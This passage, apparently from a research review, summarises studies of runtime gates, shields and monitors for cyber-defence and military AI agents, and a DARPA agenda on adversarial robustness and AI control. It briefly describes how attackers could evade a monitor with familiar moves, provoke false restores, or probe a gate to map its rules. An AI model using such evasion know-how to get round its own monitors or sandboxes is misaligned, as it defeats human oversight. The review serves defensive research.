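Against the switching attacker, the agent scored an average of −19.56, compared with −32.03 for the system that had won the original challenge. A version of the agent that was given the exact moment of the switch scored −17.84. The winning system identified the attacker only once, at the start, so it kept using the wrong defence after the switch. When the attacker did not switch, the behaviour-tree agent did slightly worse than the winner. The improvement therefore seems to come from the neural network's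 recognition of the switch rather than from the tree itself.

That network had also trained on labelled examples of the same two strategies. The result shows that the agent could switch between defences it had already learned, but not that it could handle a new attack.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2024) describes a later version of the agent with an added monitor. The monitor compares each change in the network's state with a million steps recorded for each attacker. If the change never occurred in those records, the agent restores the affected machine instead of continuing as usual. This is closer to a gate than the earlier version because it is an explicit rule with a fallback action, but it checks whether a situation is familiar rather than whether an action would do harm.

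The monitor detected the switch at the next step. With the fallback, each run then had at most two unfamiliar changes. Without it, the network kept moving into unfamiliar states even after the agent adopted the right defence. The researchers also removed everything the agent had learned about the direct attacker, so that the switch was to a strategy it did not know. The monitor still detected the switch promptly, but many more unfamiliar changes followed. The paper counts unfamiliar changes in these tests, not damage to the network, so it does not show how well the fallback protected the critical server.

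The number of alarms also depended heavily on the monitor's threshold. When the monitor flagged only changes it had no record of, it raised an alarm in 15 of 1,000 runs against the exploring attacker and 1 of 1,000 against the direct one. When it also flagged changes with a recorded probability below one in 100,000, it raised an alarm in 1,000 and 782 runs, respectively. An attacker who knew about the monitor might use only familiar moves to avoid it, or make odd moves to provoke unnecessary restores, but the scripted attackers did neither.

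In June 2026, Samaddar, Neema and colleagues, in *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, added networks that infer the attacker's last move, which the defender cannot observe directly. This table shows how often they identified both the move and its target, and how long the attacker held high-level control of at least one machine:

| Attacker | Move and target identified | Steps with high-level control, out of 10,000 |
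|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 77.7% | 82 |
| Direct | 95.3% | 903 |
| Switching | 83.8% | 724 |

The direct attacker was the easiest to predict but held high-level control for 11 times as long as the exploring one. Knowing what an opponent has just done is of limited use without an effective response, and the researchers left it to future work to train better defences using the predictions. The networks also needed training examples labelled with the attacker's true moves, which are available in a simulator but not from a real enemy.

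All these results come from simulation. A progress report to the US National Security Agency, posted on the research site SoS-VO, calls the project's findings "preliminary" and describes further evaluation on a testbed that imitates a real network more closely.

### A shield against an attacker that learns

The nearest match to a gate under adaptive attack is a network-defence game that is not specifically military. In *Shielded Analysis*, Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) computed a shield for the defender by solving a safety game, as Alshiekh and colleagues had done. They then trained an attacker and a defender against each other. The defender could take only actions that the shield allowed, so the attacker was learning to beat the defender and its shield together.

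The researchers tested five versions of the game, with different network layouts, safety rules and attacker abilities, and proved that the defender could always keep to the safety rule in each. Keeping to the rule did not always prevent heavy losses. In two layouts with nearly identical structural measurements, an average of 22.7 per cent of machines were free of the attacker in one and 80.7 per cent in the other.

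As with other shields, the proof covers only the moves that the model allows the attacker. Hsain and Almuhammadi showed that forbidding some of those moves never reduces the number of situations in which the defender is safe, so assuming a weaker attacker can make the defender look safer. In the model, both players also see the true state of the game, so the attacker cannot defeat the shield by feeding it false information.

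The following table compares these studies with the attack on the StarCraft planner, using the features of the missing test:

| Study | Military task | Gate at run time | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsain and Almuhammadi | No, general network defence | Yes, a shield | In part: the attacker learned but could not falsify facts |
| Dabholkar and colleagues | Yes, simulated battles | Only a mask for invalid orders | No, the attack targeted the planner |
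| Kricheli and colleagues | Yes, vehicle recognition | In part: rules that flag errors | No attack |
| Vanderbilt agents | In part: simulated cyber-defence | In the later version, a monitor | No, scripted attackers |
| Ly and colleagues | In part: aircraft recognition | No | No attack reported |

The military work on language models described earlier, the ARMOR 2025 benchmark and the Howard University map-symbol design, also included no test under attack.

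### What DARPA considers unsolved

In June 2026, DARPA published a research agenda with the US National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA's *AI Forge* draws on a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. It lists five open problems in adversarial robustness:

- making systems resilient to poisoned training data
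- defending against opponents who probe a system and adapt
- protecting groups of AI agents when an enemy controls some of them
- securing systems that keep learning after deployment
- measuring robustness well enough to support decisions about deployment.

The agenda states that "static defenses are insufficient" against adaptive opponents, because another AI system could launch thousands of probing attacks per second. A fixed rule base is a static defence, and an enemy who can observe which outputs a gate blocks may be able to work out its rules and look for gaps. DARPA wants defences that detect such probing and respond to it, which a gate could do by limiting repeated attempts or referring more cases to a human. Letting the gate rewrite its own rules would be riskier, because engineers could not check the new rules in advance and an enemy might influence them.

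The agenda also argues that preventing some failures of AI control will take more than "external wrappers and brittle system-level guardrails", and proposes building models that recognise their own uncertainty and ask for help. A symbolic gate is an external wrapper, so this is a reason not to rely on one alone. But the agenda also calls for secure sandboxes that strictly limit what an AI agent can do, much as an action gate does. Because checking every action could cause long delays, the agenda suggests requiring prior approval only for high-stakes actions and monitoring the rest as they happen.

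The lack of standard measurements may best explain why there is so little direct evidence. DARPA wants common measures of performance under adaptive attack, realistic assumptions about the enemy, and repeatable tests that officials can use to decide whether to certify a system. Without these, a developer who tested a gated military system would have no agreed standard for how strong the attack should be or how many bypasses and false blocks are acceptable.
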